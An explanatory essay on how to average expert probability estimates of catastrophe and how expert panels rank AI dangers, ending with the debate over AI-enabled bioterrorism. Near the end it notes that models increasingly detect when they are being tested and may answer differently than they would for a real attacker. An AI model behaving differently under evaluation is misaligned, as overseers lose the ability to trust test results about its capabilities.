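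All four methods give a result between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start from a probability of 50%, gather separate evidence, and come down to 25%. Someone who combines their evidence should go down to 10%. If the experts had instead started from 10% and both gone up to 25%, the combined answer should be 50%.

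If everyone starts by putting the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and two specialists with entirely separate evidence each arrive at 1%, their combined estimate should be about 9%, because each specialist's evidence multiplies the odds by about ten. Real panellists have mostly read the same papers, so their evidence overlaps and the combined estimate would be lower. Still, the average of their answers, 1%, could understate the risk that their combined evidence supports.

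### What the quartiles of a real panel allow

Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, with quartiles of 0.005% and 1%. Given these figures, the mean could be as low as about 0.3% if everyone in the top quarter said 1%, or as high as about 25% if they all said 100%.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that the answers follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the answers form a bell curve. This is a common assumption for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. In a lognormal distribution, the median is at the geometric middle of the quartiles:

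√(0.005% × 1%) ≈ 0.07%

The panel's actual median is more than four times higher. The lower quartile is 60 times smaller than the median, while the upper quartile is only about three times larger. So the answers are lopsided even on a log scale, with a longer tail towards tiny probabilities.

Fitting a lognormal anyway shows how badly the assumption can go wrong. The middle half of a bell curve is 1.349 standard deviations wide, and the quartiles here differ 200-fold, so the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, is:

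σ = ln(200) / 1.349 ≈ 3.93

The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which gives:

mean ≈ 0.3% × 2,240 ≈ 670%

A probability can't exceed 100%, but lowering the median to the geometric midpoint still gives a mean of about 158%. This happens because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. About 7% of the fitted curve is above 100%, equivalent to about five of the 77 forecasters giving impossible answers.

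Log-odds avoid this problem because any value, positive or negative, converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%. Fitting the bell curve to the log-odds, with the same median and nearly the same spread, gives a mean of about 9%. Log-odds also show disagreement near the top of the scale that is hard to see in ratios of probabilities. Probabilities of 90% and 99% differ by a factor of only 1.1, but their odds, 9 and 99, differ by a factor of 11.

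The 9% average is an improvement because it is at least possible, but it isn't the panel's opinion. More than half of it comes from the part of the fitted curve above 50%, where the fit places about five forecasters whether or not anyone gave such an answer. When a panel's answers are this scattered, a fitted curve can't replace looking at the individual answers in the upper tail.

### Whether extreme answers are information or noise

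People who want to keep the extreme answers usually have a decision in mind. Suppose a programme costing $20 billion would remove the danger from capability B, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. At B's mean probability of 4.48%, the programme prevents about $45 billion of expected damage, more than twice its cost. At the median of 0.3%, it prevents only $3 billion and isn't worth funding. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, $45 billion is the correct estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the most worried expert is right.

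*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same point about very low answers. If one expert says 1% and another says either 0.01% or 0.0000001%, a decision should depend mostly on whether the first expert has a good reason for the 1%. Which of the two answers the second expert gives hardly matters for the decision, but it greatly changes the geometric mean.

The most worried expert also doesn't have to be very credible for B to rank above A. The other four put B at 0.6% on average, so even a 2.2% chance that we should believe the expert who said 20% makes B's probability higher than A's.

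A tiny probability suggests strong evidence only if the forecaster started from a much higher one. One commenter on the essay ran a simulation in which forecasts started from 50%, so a forecast near 0% or 100% was a sign that the expert had learned a lot. The experts looked at the same developing evidence at different times, and those who looked later tended to give more extreme forecasts. Under these conditions, averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities.

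The essay gives a counterexample in which the less extreme number needs explaining. Before someone flips a coin 20 times, one expert gives a particular sequence of heads and tails a probability of about one in a million, as a fair coin implies. Another gives that sequence 10%. The second expert must know something, or believe they do. Catastrophes are more like the coin sequence than the simulation, at least for people who think such events are very unlikely by default. On that view, 20% is a more surprising answer than 0.01%, and a better reason to ask the expert what they know.

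The opposite case is that many high answers are mistakes, and that mistakes about small probabilities mostly push the mean up. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% can overshoot by 50 percentage points but can undershoot by at most 0.1 points. If all 100 members of a panel believe the risk is 0.1% and one of them carelessly writes 50%, the mean rises to 0.6%. Real answers vary enough for this to matter. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes AI experts whose estimates of the probability of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. On a panel of 30, one answer of 1 in 10 keeps the mean above 0.3% even if everyone else answers zero.

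There is also direct evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. College graduates' estimates fell nearly a millionfold when the format of the question changed. Some AI researchers may have written 0% or 1% when they meant a probability far below 1%. Grace notes that such answers would barely affect the survey's mean, but they could distort a geometric mean. If a fifth of a panel wrote 1% and meant 0.0001%, correcting their answers would lower the arithmetic mean by 0.2 percentage points and the geometric mean more than sixfold. High answers that should have been low would distort the arithmetic mean more, and could account for some of the gap between the researchers' mean of 16.2% and their median of 5%.

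Two examples in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why the numbers alone can't settle which average to use. In the first, nine people say the chance of winning a lottery is one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean of their answers is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a very good investment. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth.

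Now suppose the question is whether a person will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate the odds of a chance match from the sequence's length and answer one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers one in ten. The ten answers are the same as before, but this time only the tenth person is worth listening to.

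How much weight a high answer deserves depends on the reason behind it, so it makes sense to ask the expert who gave it. An expert who gives capability B 20% and can describe a route to disaster that the others missed deserves a lot of weight. If the same expert says 1 in 5,000 when asked to answer in the form "1 in X", the 20% was probably noise. Choosing the median or the mean in advance means deciding how much outliers count before learning the reasons for them.

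### Rankings that survive a change of method

Some orderings hold up under every method. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives three averages of the tournament's yearly risks for different causes of extinction, again without the zeros. (It uses the geometric mean of the probabilities, which at these sizes is practically the same as that of the odds.)

| Cause of extinction | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
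|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.12% | 0.013% | 0.0055% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.021% | 0.0013% | 0.00094% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0084% | 0.000064% | 0.000047% |

AI ranks first, nuclear weapons second and natural causes last in every column, but the ratios between their risks depend heavily on the type of average. Nuclear weapons are 2.5 times as dangerous as natural causes by the mean, and 20 times as dangerous by the median or the geometric mean. Someone dividing a budget in proportion to the risks would split it quite differently depending on which average they used.

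Rankings need more care when the averages are close. The probabilities of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues publish for 24 types of AI risk are arithmetic means, and the study highlights those above 10%. A panel's mean is 10% if everyone answers 10%, but also if a tenth of the members answer 91% and the rest answer 1%. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to their definitions of severity could move some risks across it.

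## How experts rank the dangers

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, published in June 2026, is probably the most detailed attempt so far to rank the dangers of AI. Its panel rated 24 types of risk, and the top five received almost equal ratings. The order changed when the same experts named the risks that worried them most, and surveys by other groups ranked other dangers first. Experts do disagree about priorities, but some of the differences between rankings come from how each study divided up the dangers and what it asked people to compare.

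### The MIT panel's severity ratings

The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and only 4% at companies building the most advanced AI. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the experts joined through a public sign-up form and professional networks. In total, 214 experts took part in all three rounds.

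For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the study, gives the full scale. A "substantial" harm kills up to 99 people or costs $1 million to $100 million, a "severe" harm kills up to a million people or costs up to $10 billion, and a "catastrophic" harm kills more than a million people or costs at least $100 billion. The scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, such as damage to privacy and democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to go by the worst.

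MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how these points become a single score from 1 to 5:

expected severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody takes any new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual.

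| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Probability with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
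| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" refers to AI concentrating power and wealth among those who control it, and "false information" refers to falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

The severity scores range from 3.44 to 3.49, which is too close together to rank the dangers. If experts moved just five of their 100 points on false information from "substantial" to "severe", its score would match the highest ones. The probabilities of catastrophe are further apart, but their confidence intervals mostly overlap. The probabilities do suggest that false information is less likely than dangerous capabilities to end in catastrophe, but they aren't distinct enough to rank the other four.

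Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so a comparison between two risks is partly a comparison between two groups of experts. If specialists in some fields worry more about their own subject than specialists in other fields do, the risks in those fields will rank higher as a result. The number of raters also varied. Environmental harm had the fewest, and AI systems' lack of transparency had the most.

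### Disagreement about the worst outcomes

The panel disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' median severity scores cluster around "substantial", but their views on the worst level differ sharply. They disagreed more about risks with no past cases to go by, such as misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones), dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

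The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's mean, but they also give a rough idea of how much the experts disagree, because for a given number of experts they are wider when the answers are more scattered. If all 120 experts answered on dangerous capabilities, an interval from 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Since nobody can answer below zero, there must be many low answers and some very high ones. For instance, if four-fifths of the experts said 10% and the rest said 70%, the mean would be 22% and the standard deviation 24 points. Calculated from the intervals in the same way, the standard deviation is about 29 points for weapons and cyberattacks and about 20 for false information.

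Experts' estimates may differ partly because they read "catastrophic" differently. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as an event. But a panellist commenting on cyberattacks set the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more. An expert who adds up the losses from every attack should put the probability near 100%, while one who imagines a single enormous attack could reasonably say 2%. If one expert in ten answered 100% for this reason, those answers would account for almost half of the 21% mean for weapons and cyberattacks.

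Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Cybercrime was already expensive before language models, so this choice greatly affects the total. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, their lost pay would reach the catastrophic threshold, even in a future that was good overall.

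The scale also had a gap, because a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Thompson, one of the study's leaders, closes the gap in the slides *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* by extending "severe" to $100 billion, and assumes that unclear cases round down. An expert who rounded up would have reported more catastrophes than one who rounded down, even if both expected the same losses.

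The study's supplement lists the panel's regions and employers but doesn't break down the severity ratings by either, so readers can't tell whether the few experts at leading AI companies ranked the risks differently from academics. It also doesn't give medians for the probabilities of catastrophe, which would show how much a few very high answers affect the ranking. Saeri and colleagues have released the raw data, so others could check both points.

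### How precautions change the order

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, roughly ten times the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked risks. They also changed the order of the risks. The probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell ten percentage points to 7%, and that from misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%. Environmental harm remained at 12%, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, while inequality and unemployment was at 11%.

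Saeri and colleagues suggest several reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun, or the risks may have started higher and so had further to fall. The scenario's description was deliberately short, so experts may also have imagined quite different policies. One panellist thought AI companies could ease the race with "a little bit of coordination", for example by setting up a jointly owned insurer that polices its members. Another thought current politics made it unlikely that anyone would tackle environmental harm.

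Two experts could therefore agree on how serious every danger would be without precautions and still disagree about which deserves attention, because they expect different problems to remain after governments and companies have taken the easy precautions.

### What worried the panel most

In a separate question, all the experts chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years, and this time they could choose risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a set of facts because AI feeds each of them different falsehoods.

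If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The top-ranked risk received about twice that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out of their top three. The gap of five percentage points between first and fifth place could easily be due to chance in a panel of this size.

Experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities in the top five by both severity and concern. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by concern. The gap was larger for overreliance on AI, which ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because dangers outside people's own field come to mind more easily, or because experts care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

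The experts' comments support the second explanation. One chose overreliance because it develops slowly and is hard to reverse, and passed over privacy breaches as likely but fixable. Another chose risks that were already happening and getting worse, including biased systems that influence court decisions and medical care. The two experts used nearly opposite standards, so their lists would probably have differed even if they had agreed on how likely each risk was.

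### Other panels put other dangers first

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the AI researchers they surveyed how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern according to 86% of them, and 79% said the same of manipulation of public opinion. For AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the share was 73%, as it was for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. For worsening economic inequality, it was 71%.

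The scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came lower, seventh in the survey's chart. The median answer to a question in the same survey about extinction through loss of control was 10%, so many of the researchers can't have considered the danger negligible. They may have thought it less certain than deepfakes. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

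The researchers could call every scenario extremely concerning, but the MIT panel could choose only three of 24 risks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Two groups with identical views could produce both results, with 73% of the researchers worried about engineered viruses and similar tools and 26.8% of the MIT panel putting weapons and cyberattacks in their top three.

Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel most often expected an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by a second tier of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

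| Panel | What people compared | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, severity | Expected harm by 2030, in the expert's own field | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Saeri and colleagues, concern | Up to three of 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, disinformation and influence |
| Grace and colleagues | Concern deserved over thirty years | False information, manipulation of public opinion |
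| Forecasting Research Institute | Likely causes of a harm event by 2050 | Infrastructure errors, cyberattacks, military systems |

Deliberate misuse ranks lower in the last row partly because the threshold is only fifty deaths. A faulty control system could kill that many people in one train crash without anyone intending it. The MIT threshold is a million deaths, 20,000 times as many. At that scale, weapons are a more plausible cause and transport accidents a much less plausible one. A forecaster could therefore rank infrastructure errors first in one survey and weapons first in the other without being inconsistent.

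### Where one danger ends and another begins

The categories also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute separates cyberattacks, military systems and deliberate weaponisation, but the MIT study combines them in "weapons and cyberattacks". Someone afraid of engineered viruses and someone afraid of ransomware would both choose the combined category, even if they disagree about which is more dangerous.

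Splitting a danger into several entries, by contrast, can lower its rank. The MIT list has separate entries for false information, disinformation and loss of consensus reality. About 22% of the experts chose disinformation, and about 22% chose loss of consensus reality. A single entry for both would have had between 22% and 44%, depending on how many people chose both, and so could have beaten weapons and cyberattacks by a wide margin. But merging dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks would add support to that entry in the same way.

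Saeri and colleagues give a rule for separating those two. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while harm that could equally come from misuse, misaligned AI or an accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. The rule is hard to apply consistently. The study's supplement puts a comment about casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, but Thompson uses the same comment to illustrate weapons and cyberattacks. Another panellist listed the category number for weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern but described phishing and voice-cloning scams, which the study classes as fraud.

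Some dangers on the list cause others, and experts differed on whether a danger's score should include its consequences. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe releases and a race between developers. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because other categories already covered its consequences. Suppose a company rushes out a poorly tested model and criminals use it to shut down a power grid. The first expert would count the disaster under competitive dynamics, governance failure and cyberattacks, while the second might count it only as a cyberattack. The two could therefore expect the same disasters and still rank the dangers differently.

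This double counting also means that adding up the 24 probabilities wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about that chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

### Likely dangers and severe dangers

A severity score combines how likely each level of harm is with how bad it would be, so two very different dangers can get the same score. Suppose experts give these probabilities:

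| Danger | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.5 |
| B | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 3.5 |

Danger B is three times as likely to be catastrophic, but it is also more likely to do little or no harm, and the two effects cancel out because the score treats every step on the scale as equal. The step from "minor" to "substantial" can mean a few deaths, while the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" can mean millions. B is the higher priority for preventing the largest disasters, but A is the higher priority for avoiding serious harm of any kind, because it has a 90% chance of doing at least substantial harm, compared with 75% for B.

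Similarly, false information is in the top five by severity in the MIT results, but its 12.8% chance of catastrophe is lower than that of misaligned AI (about 17%) or governance failure (about 14%). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* correctly describes the top five as the risks with the most severe expected harms. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, calls them the most likely to produce the most severe harms, which isn't true of false information if "most severe" means catastrophic. Axios lists five risks by their probability of catastrophe, so readers could easily mistake its list and MIT Sloan's for the same ranking.

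Experts who are asked how much a danger concerns them decide for themselves how to weigh its probability against the damage it would do. Suppose deepfakes have a 95% chance of doing $10 billion of damage, and an engineered virus has a 2% chance of doing $1 trillion. Deepfakes rank first by probability, but the virus ranks first by expected damage, at $20 billion against $9.5 billion. If another expert puts the chance of the virus at 0.5%, its expected damage falls to $5 billion and deepfakes rank first by both measures. So two experts may rank these dangers differently because they disagree about the virus, or only because they mean different things by "concern".

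Experts may consider a problem important without thinking it more valuable to work on than others. Grace and colleagues showed some survey respondents the argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

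### Measuring agreement about the order

Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures how closely several people agree on a ranking. It runs from 0, when the rankings cancel out completely, to 1, when everyone gives the same order. If *m* experts each rank *n* dangers without ties, one adds up the ranks that each danger received and calculates:

W = 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here S is the sum of the squared distances between each danger's total and the average total. In this invented example, three experts rank four dangers:

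| | Engineered viruses | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second expert | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Third expert | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The formula gives W = 60 / (9 × 60), or about 0.11. Cyberattacks have the best total, but their first place means almost nothing because the rankings agree so little.

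A low W doesn't show whether the experts all disagree with each other or one differs from the rest. Here, the first two experts have similar priorities, and the third nearly reverses them. Without the third expert, W would be 0.8. W also depends on the number of experts, because random rankings by *m* experts give an average W of 1/*m*. For three experts that is 0.33, so this panel agrees less than three people ranking at random would on average.

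The MIT severity ratings don't suit this measure because most experts rated only some of the risks. The question about top concerns allows a rough calculation, with each expert's three choices tied for first place and the other 21 risks tied for last. If everyone used all three choices, the percentages for the five leading risks put W between about 0.03 and 0.11. If more than 200 people chose at random, W would average below 0.005. The experts therefore share a few priorities. A W this low could come from a panel divided into a few groups with firm priorities, or from one where nearly everyone has a different list.

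## The case for putting biological capabilities first

People who rank biological capabilities first start from the fact that a pathogen copies itself and passes from person to person with no further help from whoever released it. A small group that succeeded once could therefore kill millions, whereas an attacker using bombs would need more of them to kill more people. In the formula for expected harm, the damage per success is very large, while the number of capable attackers and their chance of success are very small.

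According to this argument, those two numbers have stayed small mainly because few people know how to do the work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says high barriers to entry have kept dangerous knowledge within a limited pool of scientists, and warns that AI could turn amateurs into capable attackers. Dario Amodei makes the same case in an essay quoted in Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He fears that there are many malicious people of average ability, and that one of them will sooner or later kill millions if AI makes it easy. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents AI as speeding up a nearly century-long fall in the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons.

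The view has prominent supporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names a killer pathogen as the biggest worry. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived biological weapons, as did Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Axios calls the pathogen scenario plausible but not likely. It also cites the MIT panel's estimates of a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and a 12% chance from weapons, but both categories cover much more than pathogens.

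Most supporters limit their claim to part of biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants governments to focus, at a minimum, on AI that could help someone start a pandemic with an existing or new virus. Even this is hard to separate from beneficial work, because the knowledge that protects people from a disease can also help someone spread it. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) points out that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help to create a weapon.

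### What the specialists forecast

The 2025 study by Williams and colleagues is the largest attempt to put numbers on this argument. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a panel of 46 specialists and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Of the specialists, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. More than three-quarters held a doctorate. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, but also think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. These last two groups had presumably thought about the danger before and may have been more worried about it than most biologists are.

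Everyone estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each assuming that language models had achieved a certain result in an evaluation in early 2026. Some scenarios concerned written tests, and others what people could do in a laboratory with AI's help.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
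|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

An epidemic that just met the threshold would kill 100,000 people, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the typical epidemic killed ten million, the rise would add 120,000. Much of the case for putting biology first therefore depends on how bad the worst epidemics could be, which a question with a single threshold can't measure.

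Several other scenarios raised the median by about as much as the troubleshooting test did. The test produced a slightly higher estimate than the scenario in which half of non-experts can actually make a virus, which is odd because a demonstrated ability in the laboratory ought to be more alarming than a good test score. The gap is small for a panel of this size, but experts may have taken the score as a sign that AI had become better at science generally and would help trained attackers as well as amateurs.

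The Forecasting Research Institute plots a 95% confidence interval around each median, but individual experts' forecasts can be much further apart than the ends of that interval. On a similar question about 2028, the upper quartile of a later panel's forecasts was 200 times the lower quartile.

The generalists' results were similar to the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, specialists and superforecasters were far apart on the worst biological outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute) gives medians of 3% for specialists and 0.8% for superforecasters on an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 1% and 0.01% on extinction. The two groups may agree fairly well about whether a large epidemic will start and disagree mainly about how far it could go, though only a handful of specialists answered those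 questions. Every group in the tournament also thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so they are unlikely to have accounted for what chat models now offer.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) separately reached a roughly similar conclusion about the narrower danger of epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Righetti put the yearly probability at 0.15%, rising to 1% if AI could coach people well in both laboratory work and planning. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave median estimates of 0.1% without such coaching (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). The ranges overlap, so the reviewers were much surer that AI would raise the risk than of how large the risk was to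 begin with. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000 with AI coaching.

### A test that AI passed years early

The troubleshooting test in the 2025 study is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit working on pandemic risks, developed it with 57 virologists. The questions cover problems that come up in laboratory work and that scientists usually learn to solve through experience. Most of the experts in the study thought the capabilities they were considering would arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the top virologists on this test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, outperforming 94% of the expert virologists, according to Transformer.

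The condition in the experts' forecast has been met, so, taken literally, their median estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But someone who expects an achievement in the 2030s probably imagines that AI will by then be much more capable in other respects too. When a 2025 model reaches the same score, that person can conclude either that the danger has arrived early or that the test was easier than it seemed and is a weaker sign of danger.

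Later forecasts fit the second reading better. The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed after the result was public still gave a median of 0.3%, although the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but cost $1 trillion. This panel was made up of different people, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that forecasters as a group haven't raised their estimates fivefold because of the test.

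### How much hands-on skill matters

Sceptics argue that written tests measure the wrong thing, because a person can know every step of a laboratory procedure and still fail at it. That person may lack tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down or to teach except by working alongside others.

Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, stress that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to biological harm. They cite an experiment at RAND, a US research institute, in which 45 people worked in groups to write plans for an attack. Groups with a language model and the internet didn't produce significantly better plans than groups with only the internet. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now more than two years old. It also covered only planning, which is just one of the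 steps that the sceptics consider difficult.

Companies have since become more worried. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* drew on a 2024 OpenAI exercise. By April 2025, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching the level it classes as high risk. That reassessment is evidence against the claim that models know too little to matter, but not against the claim that knowledge isn't the main obstacle.

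SecureBio's own scientists make the most direct attack on that second claim. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak think the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. A beginner can learn routine manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Running a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months of practice, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn those skills, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees awarded by US institutions in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

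Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work with teachers and proper equipment. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret. In a 2025 laboratory trial, few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* also doubts that AI will replace expertise, and expects it to be most useful for speeding up selected kinds of analysis. The disagreement is partly about which tasks an attacker would have to master, which neither side can discuss fully in public without helping attackers.

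Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher interviewed by Transformer, suggests a reason why AI did so well on questions that seem to require experience. People may call this knowledge tacit because they need years of practice to connect and remember so many scattered facts. A language model can retain those facts without such practice, so some of what looked like manual skill may be information. This explanation is plausible for picking the most likely cause of a failed experiment from a list, but less so for fixing the experiment, which the test doesn't require.

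The two sides can also draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. Suppose an untrained attacker has a 20% chance of forming a workable plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 0.4%. If AI raises the chance of forming a plan to 80% but doesn't help with carrying it out, the overall chance rises to 1.6%. A sceptic will stress that more than 98% of attempts still fail, while a worried expert will stress that AI has quadrupled the danger. If AI also raises the chance of carrying out the plan to 10%, the overall chance reaches 8%, twenty times the original. A good estimate of AI's effect on laboratory success would therefore do more to settle this dispute than another written test.

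Companies' own tests haven't settled the question. Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get biological help from their models Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6. Transformer reports that the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out details. Anthropic said it wasn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their answers in a test may differ from those they would give an attacker.

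### Whether the bottleneck is ability or intent

If basic laboratory skills are as easy to learn as Jia and colleagues believe, many people must already have them, so a lack of ability can't be the only reason biological attacks are so rare. This somewhat weakens the case for ranking biology first, because AI can add less by lowering a skill barrier that is already low.

Sceptics often argue that few people want to carry out a biological attack. American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, in 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills to make a biological weapon don't necessarily want to use one. Batalis added that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have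 been recorded, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

Righetti's estimates show why it is only partly reassuring that few people intend harm. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million PhDs in laboratory biology would try to make a virus in a given year. With some 150,000 such PhDs, that comes to about one attempt every 22 years, so one would expect a long period without attempts even if the danger is real. In the same model, an AI coach raises the number of people able to engineer viruses from 89,000 to 981,000. Most of the added people would be even less inclined to try than the PhDs, but there are so many of them that the yearly chance of an epidemic still rises sevenfold.

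The result depends on what one assumes about the newcomers. If everyone who badly wants to cause a pandemic would already have studied biology, giving the skills to everyone else would change little. If such people are mostly too impulsive or disorganised for years of training, as the worried side tends to believe, removing the need for training would make them dangerous. There have been too few attackers to tell from data which view is right.

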